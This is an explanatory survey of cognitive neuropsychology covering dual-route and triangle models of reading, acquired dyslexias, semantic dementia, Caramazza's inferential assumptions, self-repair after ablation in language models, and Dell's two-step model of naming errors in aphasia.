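On the dual-route account, a reader can pronounce a printed word either by looking it up as a whole or by converting its letters into sounds by rule. Irregular words require lookup, invented words require the rules, and regular words can be read either way. JD has lost much of the ability to look words up, and WB has lost the ability to use the rules.

In 2001 Max Coltheart and his colleagues published a computer program based on this account, the dual-route cascaded model, or DRC. The letters of a word activate its entry in a store of spellings, which activates an entry in a store of spoken words and then the individual speech sounds. Meanwhile, a set of rules converts the letters into sounds from left to right. Both routes send activity to the same sound units. For "pint", the stored word supports the correct vowel and the rules support the vowel of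 "mint". Common words activate their entries quickly, so the model soon settles on the correct vowel, but it takes longer with rare words. Healthy readers are also slowest with rare irregular words.

Researchers can produce either disorder by damaging the DRC. If they delete the rarest words from its store of spellings, the program reads them by rule and regularises the irregular ones. If they slow down the rules, it fails on invented words.

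The DRC's designers also allow for a third pathway, from spelling through meaning to sound, but they have not programmed it. The DRC can therefore read every word it knows without any information about their meanings. According to *Modeling Reading*, a diagram that Jonathan Baron published in 1977, before the DRC was built, had a whole-word route that bypassed meaning.

### One network for every word

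In 1989 Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland challenged the view that reading needs two procedures. That view had seemed obvious because any rule that gives the right vowel in "mint" gives the wrong one in "pint", and a mental dictionary has no entry for an invented word. Their connectionist network had neither rules nor a dictionary. Letter units fed a layer of intermediate units, which fed sound units. After training on about 2,900 one-syllable words, the network pronounced 97% of them correctly, including most of the irregular ones. The same connections encoded both the usual short vowel in "-int" and the long one after *p*.

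But the network was poor at reading invented words. When Derek Besner and his colleagues tested it on two lists in 1990, it read 59% of one and 51% of the other correctly, compared with 94% and 89% for skilled readers. Even undamaged, it resembled a patient with mild phonological dyslexia. Defenders of two routes could reasonably argue that it had memorised its words and never learned how spelling relates to sound.

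The cause was that the network represented letters in groups of three. It broke "lot" into "_lo", "lot" and "ot_", and "plan" into "_pl", "pla", "lan" and "an_", where the underscore marks the edge of the word. The two words have no group in common, so what the network learned about *l* from one did not help it read the other. In 1996 Plaut, McClelland, Seidenberg and Karalyn Patterson built a new network with a unit for each letter or letter cluster before, in or after the vowel, so both words activated the same unit for *l*. It learned regular and irregular words and read invented words well. In *SD-Squared* (2007), Woollams, Lambon Ralph and colleagues trained five versions of this design, which on average read 91% of 40 invented words correctly.

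The 1996 network showed that a single pathway can read both kinds of word. It did not explain JD's case, because damage to a pathway that handles both should impair the reading of invented words as well as irregular ones.

### How the triangle model explains the two disorders

The network from letters to sounds is one side of the *triangle model*, a larger theory in which spelling, sound and meaning are all connected. A reader can get from print to speech directly or by way of meaning. Plaut and his colleagues simulated the help from meaning by giving the sound units extra input during training. This input pushed the units towards the right pronunciation and was stronger for common words.

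This changed what the direct pathway learned. Training only corrects errors, so when the extra input already produced the right answer for "pint", the direct pathway learned little about that word. It specialised in common words and typical spellings, and the network relied on the extra input for rare irregular words. When Plaut and his colleagues reduced the extra input, the network showed the pattern of surface dyslexia, losing rare irregular words first and then common irregular ones.

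Supporters of the triangle model usually attribute phonological dyslexia to damage to the representation of speech sounds. Patients can still read familiar words because the words' meanings help to restore the right sounds, but invented words have no meaning. Playfoot and colleagues list several patients with phonological dyslexia who had no general difficulty with speech sounds. These patients are evidence against the usual explanation, but not against the triangle model as a whole, because damage to the connections between spelling and sound could also produce the disorder. *Simultaneous simulations of pure, surface and phonological acquired dyslexia* (2024) describes a single triangle model in which damage to the sound component causes phonological dyslexia and damage to the meaning component causes surface dyslexia.

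So the triangle model also has two pathways, but both contribute to every familiar word, regular or irregular. Training determines how much each contributes, as in Plaut's network for concrete and abstract words. The direct pathway can learn any irregular word if training requires it, whereas the DRC's rules will never pronounce "pint" correctly, however often the program is given the word.

The two theories therefore differ on what a surface dyslexic has lost. On the dual-route account, the patient has lost part of a store of whole words that is separate from their meanings, whereas on the triangle account the patient has usually lost knowledge of the meanings.

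### Reading without meaning

*Semantic dementia* is a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words and objects are, but at first spares most other abilities. It begins in the *anterior* (front) *temporal lobes* of the brain. If the triangle model is right, semantic dementia should also cause surface dyslexia, which should get worse as this knowledge is lost.

Woollams and colleagues collected 100 sets of test results from 51 people with the disease. The patients read 168 words, half of them regular and half irregular, and half common and half rare. Woollams and colleagues measured knowledge of meaning without any reading, by averaging scores for naming pictures and for matching spoken words to pictures. They then divided the 100 results into four equal groups by this average:

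| | Mild | Mild to moderate | Moderate to severe | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture naming | 70% | 27% | 14% | 5% |
| Common regular words | 99% | 96% | 93% | 88% |
| Rare regular words | 94% | 89% | 81% | 73% |
| Common irregular words | 96% | 93% | 83% | 64% |
| Rare irregular words | 75% | 64% | 51% | 34% |
| Invented words | 82% | 70% | 84% | 74% |

The scores for meaning accounted for half of the variation in reading rare irregular words but only 2.5% of the variation in reading invented words. Only 34 of the 100 results included a test of invented words, however. General decline would not explain the difference, since invented words are at least as hard to read as rare regular ones.

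Three of the 51 patients read rare irregular words normally when first tested, despite clearly impaired knowledge of meaning. The DRC allows for such patients, because the disease could destroy meanings and leave the store of whole words intact. Woollams and colleagues suggested that individual differences were responsible: before their illness, these three might have relied less than most people on meaning when they read aloud, so they could lose more of it before their reading suffered. If so, their reading should eventually have declined, and all three did become surface dyslexic as the disease progressed.

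To model these differences, Woollams and colleagues gave their five networks different amounts of extra input during training and then reduced it. The networks' average scores predicted over 90% of the variation in the patients' average scores. This is less impressive than it sounds, because averaging removes most of the differences between patients, and Woollams and colleagues based their assumption that extreme readers are rare partly on earlier studies that had found few patients like the three exceptions. The extra input also only favoured the right sounds for each word and contained no meanings, so a store of whole words could have supplied it equally well. The simulation shows that losing word-specific help can cause surface dyslexia, but the evidence linking this help to meaning came from the patients' scores on pictures.

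### An accident of anatomy?

Supporters of the DRC attribute the association to the location of the damage. They propose that semantic dementia first destroys meanings and then spreads to neighbouring areas that store whole words.

In 2010 Coltheart, Jeremy Tree and Steven Saunders showed that the DRC could reproduce the patients' scores. They made 40,200 versions of the program with different amounts of damage to the two routes, and picked the closest match for each of the 100 results. Woollams, Lambon Ralph and colleagues, in *SD-Squared Revisited* (2010), objected that with so many versions to choose from, the method fitted both the effects of the disease and chance fluctuations in the scores. For one patient, VH, the best matches over three tests had damage to 45%, then 34.5%, then 46% of the whole-word store, while damage to the rules fell from 47.5% to 9.5%, although damage from a progressive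 disease should not decrease.

Coltheart and his colleagues had suggested that a region towards the back of the left temporal lobe might hold the whole-word store. Brain scans of two patients are evidence against this. BS, one of the 51 patients, read 95% of common regular words but only 50% of rare irregular ones, and scans before and after this test showed no shrinkage in that region. The second patient, EK, was surface dyslexic a month before a scan that also showed no shrinkage there.

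But the whole-word store could be somewhere else. Playfoot and colleagues describe a 2016 study of 45 stroke patients by Jeffrey Binder and colleagues. Regularisation errors were associated with damage to a different part of the left temporal lobe, the posterior middle temporal gyrus. Failures on a test of meaning were associated with damage elsewhere, and scores on that test did not predict how many regularisations a patient made. This is the best evidence that surface dyslexia can occur without a loss of meaning, but it does not explain why nearly everyone with semantic dementia develops surface dyslexia. Also, few of the strokes had reached the underside of the anterior temporal lobe, so the study could easily have missed a contribution from that area.

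### Can the triangle model's reply be tested?

Playfoot and colleagues object that nobody can measure how much a patient relied on meaning before becoming ill. Any patient who reads well without understanding can therefore be counted as someone who never needed to understand. They accept that this is a problem only if researchers test each patient once, and they looked for a prediction about change over time. A patient who relies little on meaning should lose fewer irregular words for the same further loss of meaning than a patient who relies on it more.

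They tested this with JD and a man, NJ. In their test of meaning, Pyramids and Palm Trees, patients choose which of two pictures goes best with a third. At first NJ did worse than JD on this test (73% against 96%) but better at reading rare irregular words (88% against 74%). On the triangle account, he must have relied less on meaning, so his reading should have declined more slowly than JD's. But his reading of rare irregular words fell by 76 points and JD's by 24, even though his score for meaning fell by only 21 points and JD's by 34.

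This is evidence against the triangle model, but it doesn't refute it. A person can score 50% on the picture test by guessing, and NJ's score fell from 58% to 52% between his last two tests, so he may have lost much more knowledge than the score could show. In the same period, his accuracy in reading rare irregular words fell from 62% to 12%. Woollams and colleagues had also predicted that readers like NJ would start to decline later, not that they would decline more slowly once they had started.

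Healthy readers provide a better test, because researchers can measure how much they rely on meaning before interfering with it. *The Role of the Anterior Temporal Lobe in Reading* (Arheix-Parras, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that used magnetic pulses to disturb the left anterior temporal lobe. The pulses had a strong effect on the reading of irregular words in people who relied more on meaning. The experiment could have failed to find this relationship, so the claim about individual differences is falsifiable.

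The reply would be little more than an excuse if its defenders allowed the differences to be unlimited. A patient called EM read irregular words perfectly despite severe loss of meaning, and as of 2007 no later results showed whether this lasted. Woollams and colleagues concede that someone could in principle read with no help from meaning, but consider it very unlikely. The reply would also be little more than an excuse if several patients like EM kept reading normally until they understood almost nothing.

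### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Recent work is still divided. *The reading brain*, from February 2026, does not choose between the two theories. *Heritable and experience-dependent cortical traits of reading ability* attributes surface dyslexia to damage to a route through meaning, while *Cognitive and neuroanatomical assessment of alexia and agraphia in Japanese* includes a separate whole-word route that bypasses meaning. The link with semantic dementia extends beyond English spelling. *Deciphering Dyslexia Phenotypes in Chinese Language Users with Primary Progressive Aphasia* reports that 16 Chinese speakers with the disease read characters worse than people with two related disorders.

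In July 2026 Arheix-Parras and colleagues tried to separate words from meanings in healthy students. They passed a weak electric current through the scalp over the left anterior temporal lobe in one session and only pretended to in another. The current made 34 students relatively faster at reading aloud words with unusual spellings, but only the rarer ones. It made no difference to how they read invented words. It also had no effect when 39 students, some of whom had done the reading task, judged whether pictures were plausible, such as one of a parrot with duck feet. A current over an area further back did slow these judgements, so the picture task could detect an effect.

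Arheix-Parras and colleagues conclude that this part of the brain links the forms of words to their meanings but does not store the meanings. That would explain why surface dyslexia and loss of meaning usually, but not always, occur together. It would also partly support each side, because the links would be specific to words, as the DRC's store is, but would still lead to meaning. However, the current reached only the outer side of the left lobe, and the right lobe may matter more for pictures. They also did not test reading with the current over the other area, so they cannot rule out that irregular words depend on meanings stored there.

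### Why the dissociation could not settle it

Surface and phonological dyslexia are good evidence against a single shared resource, but both theories have two pathways, so the double dissociation cannot decide between them. Even a more exact argument of the same kind fails. Suppose a regular word can succeed by the whole-word route or, if that fails, by the rules. Then:

regular words correct = irregular words correct + (1 − irregular words correct) × invented words correct

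On his last test, NJ read 12% of rare irregular words and 83% of invented words. From these scores, the equation predicts that he would read 85% of rare regular words (0.12 + 0.88 × 0.83), and he read 79%. Coltheart and his colleagues found that the equation's predictions correlated with the patients' scores at 0.93 for common words and 0.92 for rare ones, and took this as evidence for the DRC. Woollams and colleagues then applied the equation to scores from the triangle model, which has no separate rules, and obtained correlations of 0.94 and 0.91.

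Researchers made more progress by building both theories as working programs and comparing them with many kinds of evidence. The 1989 network read real words well, but comparing it with healthy people's reading of invented words exposed a fault. The DRC can explain the gradual loss of regular words in semantic dementia only if its rules are damaged too. The triangle model also had a problem, because the patients read invented words poorly. Woollams and colleagues had assumed in 2007 that the disease would spare these words, and in 2010 they had to add random noise to match the scores.

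The dispute also calls into question the universality assumption, that all healthy people share one cognitive architecture for an ability. In the triangle model, everyone has the same pathways, but people can differ in how much they use each. If this is right, EM would be weak evidence about most readers, however carefully researchers tested her, and they would need to know how common such patients are.

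## Does brain damage only take parts away?

Universality is one of four assumptions that the psychologist Alfonso Caramazza set out in the 1980s as conditions for learning about the normal mind from patients. He wrote the reasoning as a formula, M* = M + L, where M is the normal cognitive system, L is a lesion and M* is the patient's system. Researchers infer M* from a patient's performance, then look for a normal system that would become M* if a lesion damaged one part of it.

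The dual-route account of reading aloud has one box for looking up whole words and another for the letter-to-sound rules. WB's trouble with invented words suggests that the injury damaged the rule box and spared the lookup box. This inference depends on all four assumptions.

*Fractionation* is the assumption that brain damage can impair one component and spare others. If the brain cells for lookup and for rules were thoroughly mixed, every injury would harm both, and researchers would never find a patient like WB. They might then mistake the two components for one.

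*Modularity* is the assumption that the mind consists of modules, and Caramazza needs it only in a looser sense than Fodor's. If a single network read both kinds of word, WB's scores might reflect how the damage happened to affect that network, and researchers would infer two modules where there is only one.

*Transparency* is the assumption that damage removes or weakens parts of the normal system and adds no new ones. If WB had developed a new way of recognising words after the injury, the lookup box might exist only in WB's mind.

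If *universality* is false, WB might never have had a rule box to lose. Caramazza and Coltheart point out that psychologists who study healthy people need this assumption too.

### What can change after an injury

Patients recover, practise and find ways around their difficulties, so critics have often attacked the transparency assumption. But not every change violates it.

A patient may use old parts in a new way. For example, some people who can no longer recognise a word at a glance name its letters one by one and work out the word from them. This requires no new component, since they could name letters before the damage, but it can mislead a researcher who assumes they are reading in the usual way.

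Damage may also change the balance between existing parts. If two processes normally compete to control a response and damage slows the faster one, the slower one may start to win. This is also compatible with transparency, but it violates the stricter assumption that each undamaged part keeps contributing what it did before.

Relearning is harder to classify. A patient who practises lost words until they come back may be restoring them to the original store, which leaves the architecture unchanged, although the scores now reflect practice as well as injury. If the patient instead learns the words by a process that healthy readers do not have, practice has built a new component, and only this case clearly violates transparency. Caramazza (1992), in *Is Cognitive Neuropsychology Possible?*, accepted that if brain damage did create new functions, patients' performance would be no use for testing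 theories of the normal mind.

The case of a man known as RV shows how hard it can be to tell what brain damage has changed. He had damage in the left frontal lobe, and a scan showed low activity further back, in a region that helps people recognise shapes. Researchers showed him shapes made by filling in cells of a grid. The more complex the shape, the longer he took to compare it with another or to decide whether a cross fell on it. Healthy people showed no such effect, and RV's disappeared when the researchers removed the grid lines.

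Kosslyn and Intriligator (1992), in *Is Cognitive Neuropsychology Plausible?*, proposed that damage had slowed RV's system for shapes, so he was using an intact system for locations, which recorded the filled cells one by one. In healthy people the system for shapes finishes first, so the slower system for locations does not influence the answer. Two results count against another explanation, that RV had lost part of a component that registers lines and corners and the grid overloaded what was left. He was no faster overall at comparing shapes without the grid, and covering those shapes with random specks did not bring the effect back.

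Kosslyn and Intriligator call the transparency assumption "patently false". They argue that most connections between cortical areas run in both directions, so damage to one area changes the input to others. Damage may also lower activity in distant tissue or prompt the brain to compensate. However, their own explanation of the patient RV's results involves no new component. A theorist whose diagram already included both systems and a race between them could explain his results by slowing one system. His results are better evidence against the stricter assumption that intact parts go on contributing as before.

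Kosslyn and Intriligator objected to inferring the structure of the mind from patients' behaviour alone. They wanted researchers to keep studying patients, but also to use computer models and facts about the brain.

### When damage in one place causes trouble in another

The stricter assumption became known as the *locality assumption* after Farah (1994) argued in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain* that it is probably false in general. One of her examples was patients who can no longer identify many animals and plants but still recognise tools and furniture. The obvious inference is that the mind has a separate store of knowledge about living things.

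A simpler explanation is that people know living things mainly by how they look, and these patients have lost visual knowledge. But some of them also do badly on questions unrelated to appearance, such as which animal provides wool. They should be able to answer these questions if damage to visual knowledge left everything else working as before.

A connectionist network shows how visual damage could cause both problems. In the part of the network that represents meaning, 60 units represent visual features and 20 represent functional features, which describe what a thing does or is for. The proportions are based on dictionary definitions in which students underlined visual and functional descriptions. The definitions of living things contained 7.7 times as many visual descriptions as functional ones, compared with 1.4 times for nonliving things. In the network, living things therefore had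 an average of about 16 visual features and two functional ones, while nonliving things had about nine visual features and seven functional ones.

Damaging the visual units impaired the naming of living things more than nonliving things, while damaging the functional units impaired the naming of nonliving things only. The network produced this double dissociation although it had no separate store for either category. Damage to the visual units also disrupted information about the functions of living things, even though the functional units were intact. The units for a thing's features help keep one another active, as they did for concrete words in Plaut and Shallice's reading network, and a living thing's two functional features cannot stay active when most of its 16 visual features are lost.

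Farah concluded that researchers can do without the locality assumption and often reach a more plausible architecture that way. She made the same argument about patients who have trouble shifting their attention away from a place and patients who can no longer consciously recognise faces. The network shows only that her explanation could work. It has no new components, so it doesn't challenge the transparency assumption. *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), a commentary on her article, agrees about locality but denies that researchers must therefore adopt networks in which many units together represent each thing. It adds that much recent theoretical work had already dropped the assumption.

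### Disorders that begin in childhood

A child who has never learned to read well has not lost a normal reading system. In 2002 Michael Thomas and Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued that researchers who study such children as if they were adults with brain damage assume that everything outside the impaired component has developed normally. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith called this assumption *residual normality* and tested it by damaging connectionist networks either before or after training. The same damage could have very different effects, because a network damaged before training learned to use its remaining parts in other ways.

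In Plaut's reading network, the direct pathway from letters to sounds learned little about "pint" because other input was already supplying its pronunciation. This suggests that what one part learns depends on what the others are doing at the time, so a fault present from the start can change parts it does not directly touch. This is a strong reason not to treat a double dissociation between two children with opposite disorders like one between two adults. It is much less of a problem for research on people who had strokes as adults, because their reading system had already finished developing.

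### A changed brain need not mean a changed mind

Caramazza's main defence was that inferences from patients are justified if they lead to insight into normal thinking, and that logic alone cannot decide whether they will. His example was NG, a woman who ignored the ends of words. She missed the bottom letters of vertical words and the left-hand letters of words in mirror writing. She made similar errors when someone spelled a word aloud to her and when she spelled one herself. Caramazza concluded that people represent the letters of a word in order, from first to last, regardless of where the letters are in space, and that NG's damage affected the end of this representation.

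Kosslyn and Intriligator replied that NG might have scanned too short a distance along each word. To explain her spelling errors, they suggested that she pictured the word and then scanned the picture. This also fits the errors, but only if she relied on mental pictures even for easy words, so Caramazza's explanation is simpler. Kosslyn and Intriligator also noted that nobody seemed to have measured her reaction times, which might have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

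In 2017, Coltheart still considered transparency defensible in *The assumptions of cognitive neuropsychology*, although researchers by then knew far more about how brains reorganise after damage. One reason is that a cognitive architecture does not specify where in the brain each process happens. If a different region takes over the same process, the box diagram stays the same. Unusual activity in a patient's brain is therefore weak evidence of a new component.

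For example, JB, the patient with an average digit span of 3.4, at first had severe aphasia after an operation damaged her left hemisphere at the age of 24. She recovered normal speech and understanding, but not her short-term memory for words. Paulesu and colleagues wanted to know whether the abilities she still had came from the usual parts of the brain. They compared blood flow in her brain while she watched a series of letters and signalled each one that rhymed with B with blood flow while she judged shapes. She was right 77% of the time on the rhyming task, rising to 90% by the end, compared with 98% for healthy people.

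JB's strongest activity was in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, which is also active in healthy people during this task. Paulesu and colleagues took this as support for transparency, because the rest of the system seemed to work normally without the damaged part. But JB also showed activity in the right hemisphere, in regions opposite Broca's area and the damage, which they called the most challenging part of their results. It could mean that the right hemisphere had taken over some of the work.

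The location of activity on a brain scan does not prove whether a patient has a new component or the old one is still doing its old job. A scan is more informative when combined with experiments on how the patient performs the task, like those that showed that RV used the grid.

### Self-repair in language models

A language model can't grow new parts or relearn during an ablation, because its connection strengths stay fixed. When the experimenter removes a head, every remaining part was there before. Transparency is therefore true by design, but locality can still fail because later parts of the model often make up for some of what the missing part did, an effect researchers call *self-repair*.

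Each attention head and feed-forward block in the model reads from a running total, called the *residual stream*, and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model turns the total into a score for every possible next word. Ablating a head in an early layer changes the total, so later parts receive different input and produce different output. If their new output pushes the right word's score back up, the score falls by less overall than the head used to contribute.

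In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues found a clear case of compensation in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The researchers identified attention heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When they ablated these *name movers*, other heads did more of the copying, and heads that normally lower the name's score lowered it less.

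Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation between whole layers of a larger model in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda attributed self-repair partly to a step that rescales the running total, and partly to a small number of units that normally counteract a head and do so less when it is removed. They thought a single explanation was unlikely.

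Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair by comparing how much a head directly adds to the right word's score with how much the score falls when the head is ablated. If a head directly adds three points and ablating it lowers the score by only one, the other parts have made up two points. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that further training on sentences like the one about Mary increased the self-repair of one head in this network. This training changes the connections, so it is closer to a patient's relearning than self-repair is.

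### How self-repair hides what a part does

*The Hydra Effect* includes a toy example with two parts, the first of which contributes 5 to a total. The second could be a backup that contributes nothing while the first is working but 5 when the first is gone, so the total is 5 either way. Or the second could cancel the first, contributing −5 when the first is intact and nothing when it is gone, so the total is always 0. An experimenter who ablated the first part and looked only at the total would see no change in either case and would think that the first part does nothing, although in the backup case it normally contributes the whole total.

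Compensation by later heads could also produce a misleading dissociation. Suppose a head adds three points to the right answer's score on each of two tasks, but later heads can make up for its loss only on the first. Ablating the head then harms only the second task. The experimenter might conclude that the head is specialised for that task, even though it contributes equally to both and only the compensation differs.

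*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) shows how large the problem can be. The study tested *induction heads*, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. Ablating the five strongest induction heads in each model removed between 3.6% (in GPT-2-large) and 63.7% of the benefit the model got from seeing a random passage a second time. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating 443 of the 1,024 heads removed 97.1% of the benefit, while ablating a random selection of the remaining heads removed 2.9%.

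The study describes the small losses as compensation. But some of the other heads may already have been doing the same work as the five ablated heads, so they would not need to change. An experimenter has to measure the other heads' output before and after the ablation to tell the difference.

### Backups that were already at work

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts responsible for self-repair are active all along, although the word "backup" suggests that they wait until they are needed. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two units carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues changed this signal gradually instead of just removing it.

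They paired each statement with an opposite one and measured the signal on a scale they called the *dose*. A dose of +1 is the normal activity for the statement, −1 is the activity for its opposite, and 0 is halfway between. A backup that switched on only when the signal was lost would stay flat and then jump. Ahmad and colleagues found that the later units changed roughly in a straight line:

contribution to the right answer = baseline + slope × dose

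Suppose a later unit has a baseline of 1 and a slope of −3. At the normal dose of +1 it contributes −2, which counts against the right answer. At a dose of 0 it contributes +1, which counts in favor. The unit follows the same rule at both doses, but an experimenter who compared only these two points would think it had begun to compensate for the missing signal. Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative.

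Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses in between, typically to within 9% of a component's range. This is good evidence against a switch, although some other smooth curve might fit as well. The study covered one task and only components whose output was related to words for truth or falsity. To check a different task, Ahmad and colleagues examined the heads that Wang's group had found in GPT-2 Small. Seven of the ten they could test followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

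Intact models can also contain this kind of opposition. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the directions of what neighbouring layers add to the running total, on a scale from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed the one before it. Even values as low as −0.1 would be extremely rare between unrelated layers. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often pushed in the same direction as the missing contribution, partly replacing it.

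Opposition between neighbouring layers cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang's group discovered self-repair in GPT-2, one of the two families without this pattern. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) examines one small model, Pythia-410M, in more detail. As the experimenters removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, one after another, the backup from other heads grew. Heads that normally suppress the copied word gradually stopped doing so, and after the tenth removal they had almost no suppression left to release. When the experimenters hid the missing heads' direct output only from certain backup heads, those backup heads did not increase their contribution. They must respond partly to changes elsewhere in the model, as Farah would expect of an interactive system.

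### What should replace a missing part?

The simplest ablation sets a component's output to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, and it may not correspond to any neutral state. Suppose a unit's activity is always between 8 and 14. The later layers have learned to work with values in that range, so a zero may push them into a state that never occurred in training. If the model then fails, the cause may be the strange input rather than the loss of what the unit normally contributes. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) notes that zeroing a component irrelevant to a task can disturb later ones that matter.

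*Mean ablation* replaces a head's output with its average over many texts, and *resample ablation* replaces it with the output from a different text. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that both keep the model closer to its usual activity than zeroing does. They also remove less. A head's output is an average, which is the same for every text, plus a variation that depends on the text. Zeroing removes both, whereas mean ablation removes only the variation. If the texts all require the same grammar, mean ablation can preserve the information about grammar and remove only the information about which name comes next.

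On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, the choice of replacement value can matter a great deal. Suppose the unit's activity is 12 for a true statement and 8 for its false partner. Replacing the activity with the average, 10, gives a dose of 0 because 10 is the midpoint. Setting it to zero gives the true statement a dose of −5, far beyond the −1 that would make it look like its false partner. The false statement gets a dose of +5, so a change meant to remove the signal for "false" makes it five times as strong.

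Replacing activities with their average is not always safe either. If another pair has activities of 14 and 13, replacing them with 10 gives the true statement a dose of −7. The dose from resampling depends on which other text the experimenter uses. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing did less damage than using the average in image classifiers, perhaps because their units are often at zero anyway. Zeroing can also be the more useful test. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) used it because mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, but treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads when nothing replaces them.

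A stroke is more like setting a model component's output to zero than replacing it with its average, because dead cells send no signals. Like the rest of the model, the surviving brain tissue may then receive input unlike any it received before the damage, although the tissue has months or years to adapt. Experimenters imitating aphasia in a language model can repeat each lesion with several replacement values, which is impossible in a patient. If a dissociation appears with zeros but not with averages, the unnatural input may have caused it, or it may result from losing the constant part of the output, which averages preserve.

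## Do naming errors after a stroke show two stages of word retrieval?

Most people with aphasia have trouble finding words, and researchers usually study this by asking them to name pictures. The Philadelphia Naming Test has 175 pictures, including a cat, a ball and a stethoscope. A patient who sees the cat and says "dog" has made a *semantic error*, because the two words are related only in meaning. "Mat" is a *formal error*, related to "cat" only in sound, and "rat" is a *mixed error*, related in both ways. A patient may also say an unrelated word such as "log", a nonword such as "cag", or nothing at all.

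Someone who calls a cat a "dog" seems to have chosen the wrong word and pronounced it correctly, while someone who calls it a "cag" seems to have chosen the right word but got one of its sounds wrong. Slips of the tongue in healthy speakers also suggest that choosing a word and retrieving its sounds are separate processes. If a stroke can damage one process more than the other, patients should differ in their mix of errors as well as the number they make.

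### Two steps and two weights

In *Lexical Access in Aphasic and Nonaphasic Speakers*, Dell and colleagues (1997) applied Dell's model of speech production to patients' naming errors. As in his account of slips, activation spreads in both directions between units for meanings, words and sounds. The network has only six words. Each has ten units of meaning, and words with related meanings share three.

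The model names a cat in two stages. In the first, it activates the ten meaning units for "cat", activation spreads for eight time steps with some random noise, and the model selects the most active word. In the second, the model boosts the selected word's activation, activation spreads for another eight time steps, and the model picks the most active first consonant, vowel and last consonant.

In *Models of impaired lexical access in speech production*, Foygel and Dell (2000) introduced a version of the model in which patients differ in the strength of the connections between meanings and words (the semantic weight, *s*) and between words and sounds (the phonological weight, *p*).

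When *s* is low, "cat" gets so little activation that noise often causes the model to select another word. The second step then produces that word's sounds correctly, so the errors are real words. If *s* is close to zero, the model selects words almost at random, and most of its errors are unrelated to the picture. When *p* is low, the model usually selects "cat" but gets some of the sounds wrong. This typically produces a nonword, but sometimes produces a real word such as "mat" by chance. Formal errors can therefore arise at either step.

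To fit the model to a patient, researchers look for the values of *s* and *p* that best reproduce the patient's mixture of answers. Dell, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Voxel-based lesion-parameter mapping*, give an example in which the best values were 0.005 for *s* and 0.018 for *p*:

| | Correct | Semantic | Formal | Mixed | Unrelated | Nonword |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 20% | 7% | 15% | 2% | 29% | 26% |
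| Model | 21% | 12% | 19% | 3% | 20% | 26% |

The model matches the correct answers and nonwords almost exactly, but it makes too many semantic errors and too few unrelated ones.

### How good are the fits?

The 1997 model, which did not yet have separate weights, assumed that brain damage affects the whole network equally, either by weakening every connection or by making activation fade faster everywhere. Dell and his colleagues fitted it to 21 patients. Ruml and Caramazza (2000), in *An evaluation of a computational model of lexical access*, found better parameter values with an automatic search but still could not account for five of the patients. In their reply, *The Role of Computational Models in Neuropsychological Investigations of Language*, Dell, Schwartz and colleagues (2000) called this analysis "completely at odds with current practice" in the use of models.

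Foygel and Dell's version is more relevant to the question of two stages because it allows damage to affect one step more than the other. In 2006 Myrna Schwartz, Dell and others fitted it to 94 patients whom they had not selected for a particular type of aphasia. It explained 94.5% of the variation in the patients' answers, although a few patients did not fit.

A model can explain a high percentage of the variation and still make large errors in its predictions. In *Interactivity and Continuity in Normal and Aphasic Language Production*, Ruml, Caramazza and colleagues (2003) built a new network to suit Italian words and tested both versions on 50 Italian patients. The version with *s* and *p* explained 86% of the variation, but its best fit differed significantly from the answers of 18 patients (36%). The older version's best fit did so for 21 (42%). Patients vary most in how often they are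 correct and how often they produce nonwords, and the newer version predicted both very well. But it explained only 27% of the variation in semantic errors, and for formal errors it was less accurate than assuming that every patient was average.

The model cannot produce many semantic errors without also producing many formal and unrelated ones. Semantic errors become common only when "cat" is barely more active than the other words, and the model then often selects "mat" or "log" too. Some of the Italian patients made semantic errors in more than 15% of their answers. Ruml and colleagues suggest that their laboratory may attract patients whose knowledge of meaning is damaged, and the model does not simulate such damage. Dell and Schwartz accept that when such a patient makes semantic errors, the fitting procedure wrongly attributes them to weak connections and lowers *s*.

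Another objection is that two adjustable numbers may be enough to fit almost any set of patients. Ruml and colleagues used a standard statistical method, with no theory of speech in it, to summarise each patient in two numbers. These numbers captured 93% of the variation among the Italian patients and 90% among the 21 patients from 1997. A percentage in the nineties therefore gives little support to a theory of naming. But the statistical method could use whichever two dimensions suited the patients, while the structure of Foygel and Dell's network limits the mixtures that *s* and *p* can produce. The network could therefore fail to fit some patients, as it did with 18 Italian patients.

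The fits do not help decide whether sounds influence the choice of words. When Ruml and colleagues removed all the connections that carry activation backwards, the network still explained 85% of the variation and failed to fit 19 patients instead of 18.

The patients' errors are evidence against a single shared resource. In the 1997 model, as damage gets worse, every patient's responses should approach the same nearly random mixture, mostly nonwords. Some of the severely impaired Italian patients produced many nonwords, but others produced very few. Two patients who name equally few pictures can therefore make quite different errors, so at least two things must be able to go wrong, though they need not be Dell's two steps.

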